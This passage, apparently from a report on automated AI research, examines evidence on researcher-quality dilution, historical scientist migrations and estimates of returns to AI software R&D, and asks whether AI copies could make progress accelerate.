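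The later version of the paper, which the *American Economic Review* lists as accepted, extends the data to 2021. In its appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall in ability since 1960 at 52.6 per cent. The appendix's employment figures by race and sex together imply that the research share of the labour force nearly tripled, from about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent.

### A lower estimate of idea difficulty

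If the average researcher is half as able, some of the fall in research productivity has nothing to do with ideas. With steady growth and λ = 1, the idea production function gives:

β = (growth in the number of researchers + growth in their average ability) / growth of A

In their 2024 draft, Ekerdt and Wu give an example in which the number of researchers grows by 2.6 per cent a year and TFP by 1.5 per cent. If researchers' average ability is constant, β is 1.72. But they estimate that average ability falls by about 1.2 per cent a year, so effective research effort grows by only 1.4 per cent and β is 0.93. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, this lower β raises predicted long-run income growth from 0.58 to 1.08 per cent a year, a factor of 1.85.

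The correction also moves β to just below 1, so a researcher of constant ability adds slightly more ideas each year instead of fewer.

The factor of 1.85 is less certain than the fall in ability. The same draft reports that the number of researchers rose more than sixfold in 57 years, or about 3.1 per cent a year instead of 2.6. Using 3.1 per cent lowers β from 2.1 to 1.3, which is still above 1, and makes the predicted growth rate only 1.6 times as high. The abstract of the revised *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* is also more cautious, referring to "substantial upward revisions" where the 2024 abstract reported that long-run growth would nearly double.

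Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by graduates' wages partly to allow for falling researcher quality. Ekerdt and Wu point out that this doesn't work if graduates' average quality, and so their wage, is falling too. Suppose 1,000 researchers are replaced by 1,000 who are half as able and earn half as much. Research spending halves, but if the average graduate's ability and wage have also halved, dividing spending by that wage still gives 1,000 researchers.

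The correction is large, but much of the decline remains. If growth is flat and the number of researchers rises sixfold, output per researcher falls sixfold, and output per unit of ability still falls about threefold.

### How far to trust the estimate

Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay, and they attribute the entire rise in the spread of graduates' earnings to selection. Earnings can spread out for other reasons, such as new technology or stock options favouring people who were already well paid. The estimate is quite sensitive to this assumption. If a tenth of the increase in both groups had some other cause, the fall in ability would be roughly 45 per cent instead of 52.6, according to the sensitivity figures in the 2026 appendix.

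In one of several checks, Ekerdt and Wu found that earnings spread out by a similar amount among researchers under 35. This suggests the spread didn't widen merely because older researchers were living well off past successes while younger ones struggled to find new ideas, which could have happened without any change in ability. Adjusting for sex and race barely changed the result either.

Test scores provide more direct evidence, because they don't depend on pay. Two American surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, gave young people the same kind of aptitude test and recorded their later careers. Scientists and engineers in the second group had lower and more varied scores than those in the first. Scores in other occupations did not change in this way.

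Patent records give similar evidence. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43 per cent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu treat this as only suggestive, because the data cannot fully separate ability from experience. New inventors may also need longer to become productive because there is more to learn, which would be a form of rising idea difficulty, the effect Ekerdt and Wu are trying to separate out.

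*Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2025) links Danish records on family background and education to data on who obtains a PhD and who becomes an inventor. Denmark quickly increased PhD enrolment after a policy change in 2002, and the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially. IQ is an imperfect measure of research ability, but it is independent of wages. In the paper's growth model, scarce talent makes research subsidies less effective than standard models predict, because some of the extra money goes to hiring less able people. Education subsidies can make research subsidies more effective by bringing in talented people who could not otherwise afford to train.

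Dilution therefore depends on whom a country has been leaving out. *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage* finds that the expansion of British universities from the 1960s drew in progressively less talented students from advantaged families. Its model suggests that other policies could have admitted more disadvantaged students and raised the average cognitive ability of graduates.

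Immigration can provide another pool of potential researchers. The foreign-born share of the American labour force rose from 5.6 per cent in 1970 to about 18 per cent in 2021, and in 1970 foreign-born graduates were more than twice as likely as American-born ones to do research. Ekerdt and Wu tested how much this could matter by assuming that all such differences reflect ability. This assumption reduces the estimated fall since 1970 from 37.6 to 31.7 per cent, but it also implies that the average immigrant in 2021 was 85 per cent more able at research than the average American-born worker, which they find extremely implausible.

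### What copies would avoid

A laboratory can run more copies of an AI model without lowering the average ability of its researchers. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, a sixfold increase in American researchers only about tripled total research ability, while six times as many copies would provide six times as much. This puts a rough number on the argument that copies of Ava, the talented engineer, would be better than the next people her employer could hire.

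The comparison assumes that copies can do the additional work as well as the work they already do. A model that writes excellent code may be poor at choosing experiments, in which case new copies will be less useful once the laboratory runs out of code to write. The comparison also assumes that the laboratory has enough hardware to run the same model every time. If it gives less important tasks to a smaller, cheaper model, it lowers the average ability of its workforce, much as a growing university does.

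Ekerdt and Wu's estimate also says nothing about overlap, which equal ability does not reduce.

A forecaster could count the benefit of undiluted copies twice. If an estimate of λ comes from human headcounts, some of its shortfall below 1 may be due to dilution, which would be a reason to use a higher λ for copies. But if the forecaster has already corrected the historical data for ability, as Ekerdt and Wu do, the correction has lowered β instead, and raising λ as well would be a mistake. Their β of 0.93 also doesn't mean that AI research would accelerate, because it describes the whole economy, not software.

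### How unevenly scientists' output is spread

Average ability can fall even as the number of exceptional people grows. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, the most able graduates of 1960 would still have gone to college in 2017, alongside the newcomers. How much this matters depends on how much better the best researchers are than the rest.

William Shockley examined publication records from large laboratories in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) and found that researchers' output was roughly lognormal. He suggested this was because a paper requires several skills, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. If output depends on the product of these skills, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of eight of them will produce about 25 times as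 much.

The same arithmetic would apply to an AI model. Improving each of eight skills by 10 per cent would more than double the output of every copy. But a model that was nearly useless at one skill would produce very little, however good it was at the others.

Later data confirm that output is very uneven. *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (2018) reports that distributions of output among Italian professors are on average highly skewed towards a few very productive people, even among those above the mean. The shape differs between fields, so a single figure for the spread of ability among all scientists would be misleading.

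Publication counts measure what researchers produced with the resources they had, but when deciding whom to fund or copy, it is more useful to know what each would produce with a little more. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science (2025)* estimates this from a survey of researchers and again finds a highly skewed distribution. Funding goes disproportionately to the more productive researchers, but the match is far from perfect. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, allocating the existing money better would produce as much extra science as raising total budgets by about 40 per cent. A laboratory that can choose which researcher to copy can avoid some of this waste, provided it can tell who is good.

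Some of the measured spread comes from training rather than talent. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison, 2026) compares economists who earned PhDs at eight leading American departments with similar graduates of other American schools. The first group produces 60 to 75 per cent more impact-weighted publications, and neither editorial connections nor the influence of fellow students seems to explain the gap.

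Weaker researchers also tend to leave research, which gradually undoes some of the dilution. *Publish or Perish (2023)*, which covers 5.6 million biomedical articles, shows that the quality of a scientist's work tends to decline with age, though simple averages can hide this because abler authors keep publishing for longer. The lower pay of the people who left research in Ekerdt and Wu's data fits the same pattern of weaker researchers leaving.

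Pay varies less than output does. In 1960 the variance of log earnings among American researchers was about 0.20. If earnings were lognormal, someone 3.1 standard deviations above the median would have earned about four times the median, which is close to the 3.7 in the earlier example of copying an exceptional researcher. By 2017 someone at the same point in the distribution would have earned more than seven times the median. If ability varies as much as pay does now, or as much as publications do, the example understates both the value of copying the best person and the chance that a larger and more varied workforce contains someone better.

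### Soviet mathematicians in America

Workforce trends unfold over decades, and many other things change in that time. When scientists arrive or leave suddenly, it is easier to see what they themselves contributed.

For much of the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West and developed their own specialities. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand emigrated, and over 300 settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not. Since both groups faced the same national conditions, a difference between them that appeared after 1992 probably came from the Soviet arrivals.

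The Americans in the overlapping fields began to publish less than the other Americans. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper that attracted exceptional attention. The newcomers' own papers roughly filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

Universities did not create a new professorship for each arrival, and leading journals had limited space, so getting about the same number of papers from more mathematicians does not necessarily mean that λ was close to zero. An American who lost a job to a better Soviet mathematician stopped publishing for lack of a job, even if plenty of theorems were left to prove. The study is good evidence about competition for posts, but much weaker evidence about how much mathematics the larger group could have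 produced if universities had employed everyone. Paper counts can also miss the value of Soviet ideas that were new to the West.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and politically unwelcome people from the civil service, which included university staff. The mathematics department at Göttingen, then one of the best in the world, lost Richard Courant and Emmy Noether, while some other departments lost nobody. Because the government did not choose its victims by the quality of their research, the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few.

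In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger studied PhD students in mathematics. Students in departments where faculty quality was one standard deviation higher were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors.

In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no effect on the output of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts when they lost good colleagues, even outstanding ones. He had expected them to suffer from the loss.

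The dismissals did harm departments as a whole. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared their effects with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations. This damage persisted in the long run, and losing star scientists was especially harmful. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered.

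The results fit together if exceptional scientists matter mainly through their own work and the people they train and attract. The colleagues who remained carried on as before, but the department lost its best papers, its students learned less, and it struggled to recruit replacements of the same quality. However, all German universities worked under the Nazi regime, so comparing departments misses any harm that affected them equally. Losing ten professors is also not the exact reverse of gaining ten.

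The absence of an effect on colleagues is a mildly encouraging sign for copies, because it suggests that a group's output can be close to the sum of what its members do separately, at least when they choose their own problems. The long-lasting damage is a warning that researchers' quality matters as well as their number, since German universities could fill the empty posts but did not recover what they had lost by doing so.

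### Émigré chemists and American inventors

Some of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patenting in the émigrés' research fields with American patenting in the fields of other German chemists, before and after 1933. Patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

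Émigrés might have gone mainly to fields in which American chemistry was already taking off, or found jobs only where it was weak. To account for both possibilities, Moser and colleagues also used the fields of all chemists the Nazis had dismissed, whether or not they reached America. This second method confirmed a substantial increase.

Established American inventors did not become more productive. The growth came from new people who entered the émigrés' fields. Some of them might otherwise have patented something else, in which case the gain for American chemistry as a whole was smaller than 31 per cent. Patents also leave out much of what a chemist contributes, including teaching and unpatented science.

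### Why the arrivals had different effects

The studies of the Soviet and German arrivals measured different things, which is why their results look opposite. Borjas and Doran found most clearly that established American mathematicians did worse after the Soviet arrivals, while Moser and colleagues mainly found that a field grew after the German arrivals. Neither study found that newcomers made the people already working in a field more productive.

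Room to expand probably explains much of the difference in total output. Mathematicians depended on a nearly fixed number of university posts. Chemists could also work in industry, and the patent office sets no limit on the number of patents. An AI laboratory resembles a mathematics department if its copies have to compete for a fixed supply of experiment compute, because a better copy may only take an experiment slot from a worse one. If the work needs little besides thinking and writing code, more copies can contribute.

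The knowledge newcomers bring also matters. The German chemists had expertise that few Americans had, and they could teach it to people who then entered the field. But new knowledge alone does not guarantee growth, since the Soviets brought it too. An extra copy of a laboratory's own model brings no such expertise. A model from a rival developer would be more like the émigré chemists, because it could teach methods that the laboratory's own model had never learned.

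## Estimates of returns to research in AI software

Because r is about 5 for chips but only 0.3 for the whole economy, several groups have tried to estimate it for AI software. Most of their central estimates fall between 0.8 and 2, close enough to the threshold of 1 that whether r exceeds it often depends on how they count research effort.

### How to estimate r

As long as research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose that over six years a field's software efficiency doubles six times while its number of researchers doubles four times:

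r = 6 / 4 = 1.5

To keep up the same pace after efficiency doubles again, the field needs 2^(1/1.5), or 1.59, times as many researchers. If the researchers are copies of an AI model on fixed hardware, doubling efficiency lets twice as many copies run, so progress speeds up. If the number of researchers had doubled eight times over the six years, r would be 0.75. The next doubling of efficiency would then require 2.52 times as many researchers but let only twice as many copies run, so progress would slow.

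In their Forethought report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r in nearly the same way, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. In their example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half, but if it takes six, they need three months. If every later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, r is about 1.7. If it takes three times as many, r is about 0.6.

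The growth rates in this calculation are hard to measure. The relevant efficiency for the feedback loop is how many AI researchers the hardware can run, but most of the data show how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research has similar returns on the two measures.

### Chess programs and other early estimates

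The most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play. Erdil and colleagues convert that improvement into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measure research effort by the number of tests that developers run on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, estimates r for chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true value could be above it.

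For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point each, an average rate of progress over several years. They combined it with the number of people publishing in the field and a deliberately vague set of starting assumptions. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The computer-vision estimate has a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

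Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight because the data are better. But the input in the chess data is the number of tests run on computers, so the 0.83 describes the returns to running more experiments at least as much as the returns to employing more researchers.

A more basic problem, reported by Erdil and colleagues, is that the data often cannot reject λ = 0, which would mean that researchers make no difference. If research effort matters, a model that includes it should fit the record of progress better than one that ignores it, but often no available measure of effort passes this test. Nobody believes that λ is really zero, but when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly for years, a simple upward trend fits about as well as any theory of what caused it.

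Later work has started from these figures. Tadepalli reports that Eth and Davidson put r for AI software between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that software progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, after the initial jump from automation.

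### Three areas of AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, the kind of AI most likely to do the research. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each area.

| Area | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
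| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates are above 1, and for language models the whole interval is above 1. Taken at face value, these estimates are the best evidence that automated software research would accelerate.

Ho and Whitfill have reservations about this estimate, partly because ideas spread between research areas. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves that work out, but counting all computer vision papers would include many that did nothing for language models. The output data are also limited. They consist of one average growth rate, so the estimate relies on the assumption that progress was constant, although the arrival of models that reason at length before answering may have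 sped it up.

They also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, staff grew at a rate of about 0.85 a year and spending on computing power at about 1.3, while the efficiency of training language models improved at about 1.1. (A rate of 1.1 means that efficiency roughly tripled each year.) Computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight:

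r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The result depends on what counts as research effort. If only staff count, the same data give 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. Neither 0.96 nor 1.29 applies to a laboratory that adds AI researchers but no hardware for experiments. If people and experiment compute are moderately good substitutes (σ = 1), only the researchers' one-third share of the effort grows, so the estimate falls to a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction brings all their central estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

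Other errors could make estimates of r too low or too high. If university researchers contribute to progress at AI companies, total effort has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own staff, which would make r higher than estimates based on company data. Ho and Whitfill add that outside ideas may matter less, because nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models. Chan and colleagues mention that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would also make the estimates too low. The estimates could instead be too high because computing power grew very fast throughout the period, and some software advances may have been possible only because of that growth.

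A fall in researchers' average ability would also raise the estimate. Suppose company staff grew at a rate of 0.85 but rapid hiring lowered their average ability by 10 per cent a year. Effective effort would then have grown at about 0.74, and the estimate based on staff alone would rise from 1.29 to 1.48. Ekerdt and Wu measured the fall in average ability for the American research workforce, but nobody has done so for AI companies.

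The biggest assumption is that estimates based on the past will apply to the future. Ho and Whitfill doubt that an equation designed for a research workforce that grows by a few per cent a year would still hold if AI multiplied that workforce by a thousand within a few years. Like Trammell, they object that the equation sets no limit on what parallel work can achieve. They also say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would arguably achieve little.

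### Why the data do not give λ

As with chips, steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/β, while the immediate gain from more copies depends on λ. If r is 1.4, every row of this table fits the same history:

| λ | β | Immediate speed-up from 100 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 631 times |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 4 times |

The statistical method does produce separate values, which Chan and colleagues average over Ho and Whitfill's three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.4 means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated work and even made one another more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data, though they hope the ratio of the two is more reliable. Because there is only one growth rate for each area, the separate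 values come largely from the assumptions used in the calculation.

The choice also affects later acceleration. Chan and colleagues use the two averages to calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, if efficiency doubles in 4.5 months at the start and nothing else slows progress. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold rise would take about three years.

To separate λ from β, an economist needs to see effort change suddenly while the level of technology stays about the same. A company that doubled its research staff overnight would be such a case if the new staff were as good and as well equipped as the old. But AI companies have grown quickly but fairly steadily, and they bought computing power at the same time.

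### Can researchers replace experiments?

A new training method may seem promising in theory but fail when someone tries it. Extra AI researchers will mostly wait for hardware if every idea needs a large experiment, but they can make progress without more hardware if careful thought can replace some experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses AI companies' purchases to estimate how easily computing power can substitute for researchers. Its data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If a company can easily use computing power in place of researchers, it should respond by buying much more computing power per researcher. The strength of this response gives an estimate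 of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

The estimated response was strong, with σ at 2.58 and a standard error of 0.34. Because σ is above 1, a shortage of experiment compute would slow a laboratory full of AI researchers but would not stop its progress from accelerating if r is also above 1.

They then redefined the second input as the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, since researchers may depend more on these than on a fixed amount of computing power. Those models grew very quickly. If the price of computing power halves while the largest models come to need four times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs twice as much as before. Companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests they were paying for something they could not do without rather than switching to a cheaper input. With this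 definition, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The conclusions about automation differ as much as the estimates do. With σ below 1 and a fixed supply of experiments, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances (β below 0), which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

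The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research. They had one press report, which put OpenAI's research computing at a third of its training computing in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption especially weakens the estimate near zero. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input that the estimate is about. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

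The high estimate is also less robust than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though only by about one standard error. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

Other evidence gives some support to the idea that experiments must get larger. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports that the software improvements that help most at large scale are roughly those that take the most computing power to find and confirm. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AI researchers became steadily better at such predictions, the same hardware could run a growing number of useful experiments. A fixed advantage would not be enough, because it would raise that number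 only once.

More efficient software is a less certain solution. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same machines. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this gain disappears because better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, and experiments have to grow to match. To benefit, the laboratory would have to stop improving its largest models for a while and use the saved computing power for experiments.

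A ceiling on the pace of progress can also be high enough to matter little for several years. Unlimited researchers could only double the pace if σ is 0.5, as in the example of the chemists, but could raise it about 30-fold if σ is 0.83, as Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Researchers and compute are complements at both values, and existing data can't distinguish between the two.

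### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Tadepalli estimates the returns separately for efficiency and capability, using the model that divides research into tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do. That model has two limits on how much research a laboratory can do.

If hardware and staff are fixed, the total amount of human and AI labour rises only when AI becomes more efficient. The tasks left to people also set a ceiling, and only AI learning to do more of those tasks raises it.

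The table describes a laboratory with 1,000 people and a σ of 0.5 between tasks. Its last column uses Tadepalli's formula to express the laboratory's research effort as a number of human researchers.

| AI labour (in human researchers) | Share of tasks AI can do | Total research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 92,500 |
| 2 million | 90% | 96,100 |
| 1 million | 95% | 294,000 |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 1,001,000 |
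| 1 million | 99.99% | 1,001,000 |
| 2 million | 99.99% | 2,001,000 |

When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only 4 per cent, because people are already the bottleneck. Teaching AI half of the remaining tasks more than triples research effort. Once AI can do 99.9 per cent of the tasks, doubling the AI labour nearly doubles research effort, but teaching AI more tasks adds nothing, because the same million AI researchers have to cover them all.

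Rearranging Tadepalli's two conditions for acceleration gives each limit its own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

As before, η describes how fast better technology raises efficiency, and μ describes how fast it shrinks the share of tasks left to people. The long-run outcome depends on the lower of the two returns, which must be above 1.

### Measuring efficiency

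Like r itself, both returns are ratios of growth rates, so Tadepalli can estimate them without knowing λ or β. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown at a continuously compounded rate of about 0.86 a year since late 2022. For the efficiency of AI software, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates and gets 0.92:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Doubling research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the 2 times needed to keep progress steady. The four estimates behind the average differ widely.

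| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score, without the gain from better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
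| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 9 per cent | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The estimate based on prices gets half the weight because it concerns the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. But it comes from less than two years of data on a few publicly released models.

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without later inventions. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from inventions that help more in larger training runs. A laboratory with fixed hardware would keep the benefit of these inventions at its present scale, but that benefit would no longer grow as it did when training runs were getting larger. If most past progress was of this kind, the other three rows overstate what AI researchers could achieve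 without new hardware.

The growth of research effort is nearly as uncertain. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year. Using that figure for the growth of research effort would give efficiency returns of about 4.4, while including experiment compute in research effort would give 0.80. Tadepalli's simulations allow for including experiment compute but not for using sector-wide staff growth, so someone who thinks that the whole sector contributes to progress at the leading companies should expect higher returns than Tadepalli reports.

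### Measuring capability

Nobody has published a full list of the tasks in AI research that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For the best models, it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

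To turn this into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. METR's tests suggest that the amount of work in tasks above a given length follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people.

Only part of this progress comes from software, because companies also trained their models with more and more computing power. Tadepalli credits software with 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons. With σ at 0.61, a value borrowed from a model of AI's effect on the economy, the calculation is:

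capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the time horizon. With unrounded inputs the result is 3.45. Doubling research effort raises the ceiling set by people's remaining tasks about 11-fold, while steady progress requires only a twofold rise.

This apparently comfortable result depends on a few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks used to estimate the exponent take a person more than four hours. The longest takes 18.5 hours, while research projects often last months. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent falls to 0.52 and the returns in capability fall to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, those returns would be about 0.5.

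A task's length is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. METR's tasks have a clear goal and automatic scoring, while choosing a research direction has neither. An AI system might write code for a week without help and still be unable to make a decision that takes an experienced researcher an hour.

### Acceleration in half of the simulations

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from plausible ranges.

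| | Best single estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of the simulations. In another 37 per cent, AI learns new tasks fast enough but does not become efficient fast enough. The reverse happens in 7 per cent, and both fall short in the remaining 7 per cent.

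The median for capability returns in the simulations is 2.01, well below the single estimate of 3.45. This is mainly because Tadepalli's preferred values for σ and the Pareto exponent are in the upper parts of their ranges, so most random draws are less favourable. The 3.45 figure is therefore rather optimistic as a central estimate. The conclusion that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, since efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of the simulations.

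The 49 per cent is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so if Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero is right, progress would stop accelerating even in simulations where both returns are above 1.

Another omission could instead make the figure too low. The model treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task, such as choosing experiments, only as a gain in efficiency on that task, as if a laboratory had more copies of an ordinary researcher. Superhuman research taste might be worth much more than those extra copies.

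The model also assumes that people will always have to do some tasks. If AI could do every task, acceleration would depend only on the efficiency condition. On Tadepalli's figures, this would raise the chance of acceleration from 49 to just 56 per cent, because efficiency is already the main obstacle.

### What would narrow the ranges

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Progress accelerates in 85 per cent of simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none in the fifth with the slowest. AI companies know what it costs to run each of their models at a given level of performance, so they could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the figures.

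AI companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring. These figures would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to apply everywhere. Publishing them is becoming more urgent because AI now writes most of the code at leading companies and staff numbers no longer capture all the research effort. An estimate that left out the AI researchers would understate the growth of effort and overstate r.

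Estimates of capability lack a public list of real research tasks. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. It has published only totals. The full list would show whether the work left to people is shrinking, so researchers would not have to infer this from the length of test tasks.

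Some questions need experiments rather than historical data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group improves the software. Because the amounts would be random, the result would not depend on guesses about why companies bought as much computing power as they did. They also propose testing how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of past software progress came from better training data. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

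The same design could also estimate λ. A laboratory could give randomly chosen projects ten times as many copies for a few weeks, holding experiment compute fixed for some and raising it tenfold for the others. If the projects with more compute progressed ten times as fast, the copies would hardly be duplicating one another's work. If they progressed only twice as fast, λ would be about 0.3. Comparing the two groups would show how much of any shortfall from a tenfold speedup came from a lack of compute.

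## Experiments that add more AI agents

Several research groups have run small experiments that vary how many AI agents work on a problem, how different the agents' ideas are, or how much the agents communicate. An agent here is a running copy of a language model that can write code, run it and read the results.

### From one agent to 1,024

In the largest of these experiments, described in *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6-sol to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The agents had six hours and no internet access. They could run the original program but not read its code. With no one managing them, each agent claimed a piece of work on a shared board, wrote it, and merged it into the common code. The score is the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes.

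| Agents | Tests passed | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.89% | |
| 128 | 50.94% | 2.4 points |
| 1,024 | 55.06% | 1.4 points |

The larger teams used far more computing power. Zhan and colleagues started the agents gradually, so the last of the 1,024 joined after about 1 hour 45 minutes. If every agent worked until the end, the team of 128 worked about 700 agent-hours and the team of 1,024 about 4,800, compared with 6 for the single agent. The last four points therefore took more than 4,000 agent-hours.

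Pandoc was a favourable case. Across five programs, including pandoc, the average score rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 28.8 per cent with 128. Pandoc's score rose by 17 points, while the other four programs gained an average of 7.6.

All the agents used the same model and instructions, apart from an identification number, but they still divided up the work. In teams of 128, agents began to choose reviewers with relevant experience and go back to them later. In the team of 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code. Unlike Thompson's house painters, copies that can see which tasks the others have claimed can choose different ones.

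Final scores do not give λ directly, because the last tests are probably harder to pass than the first. It is better to compare how long different teams take to reach the same score. In the idea production function:

time to reach a given level = (a number that depends on the level) / L^λ

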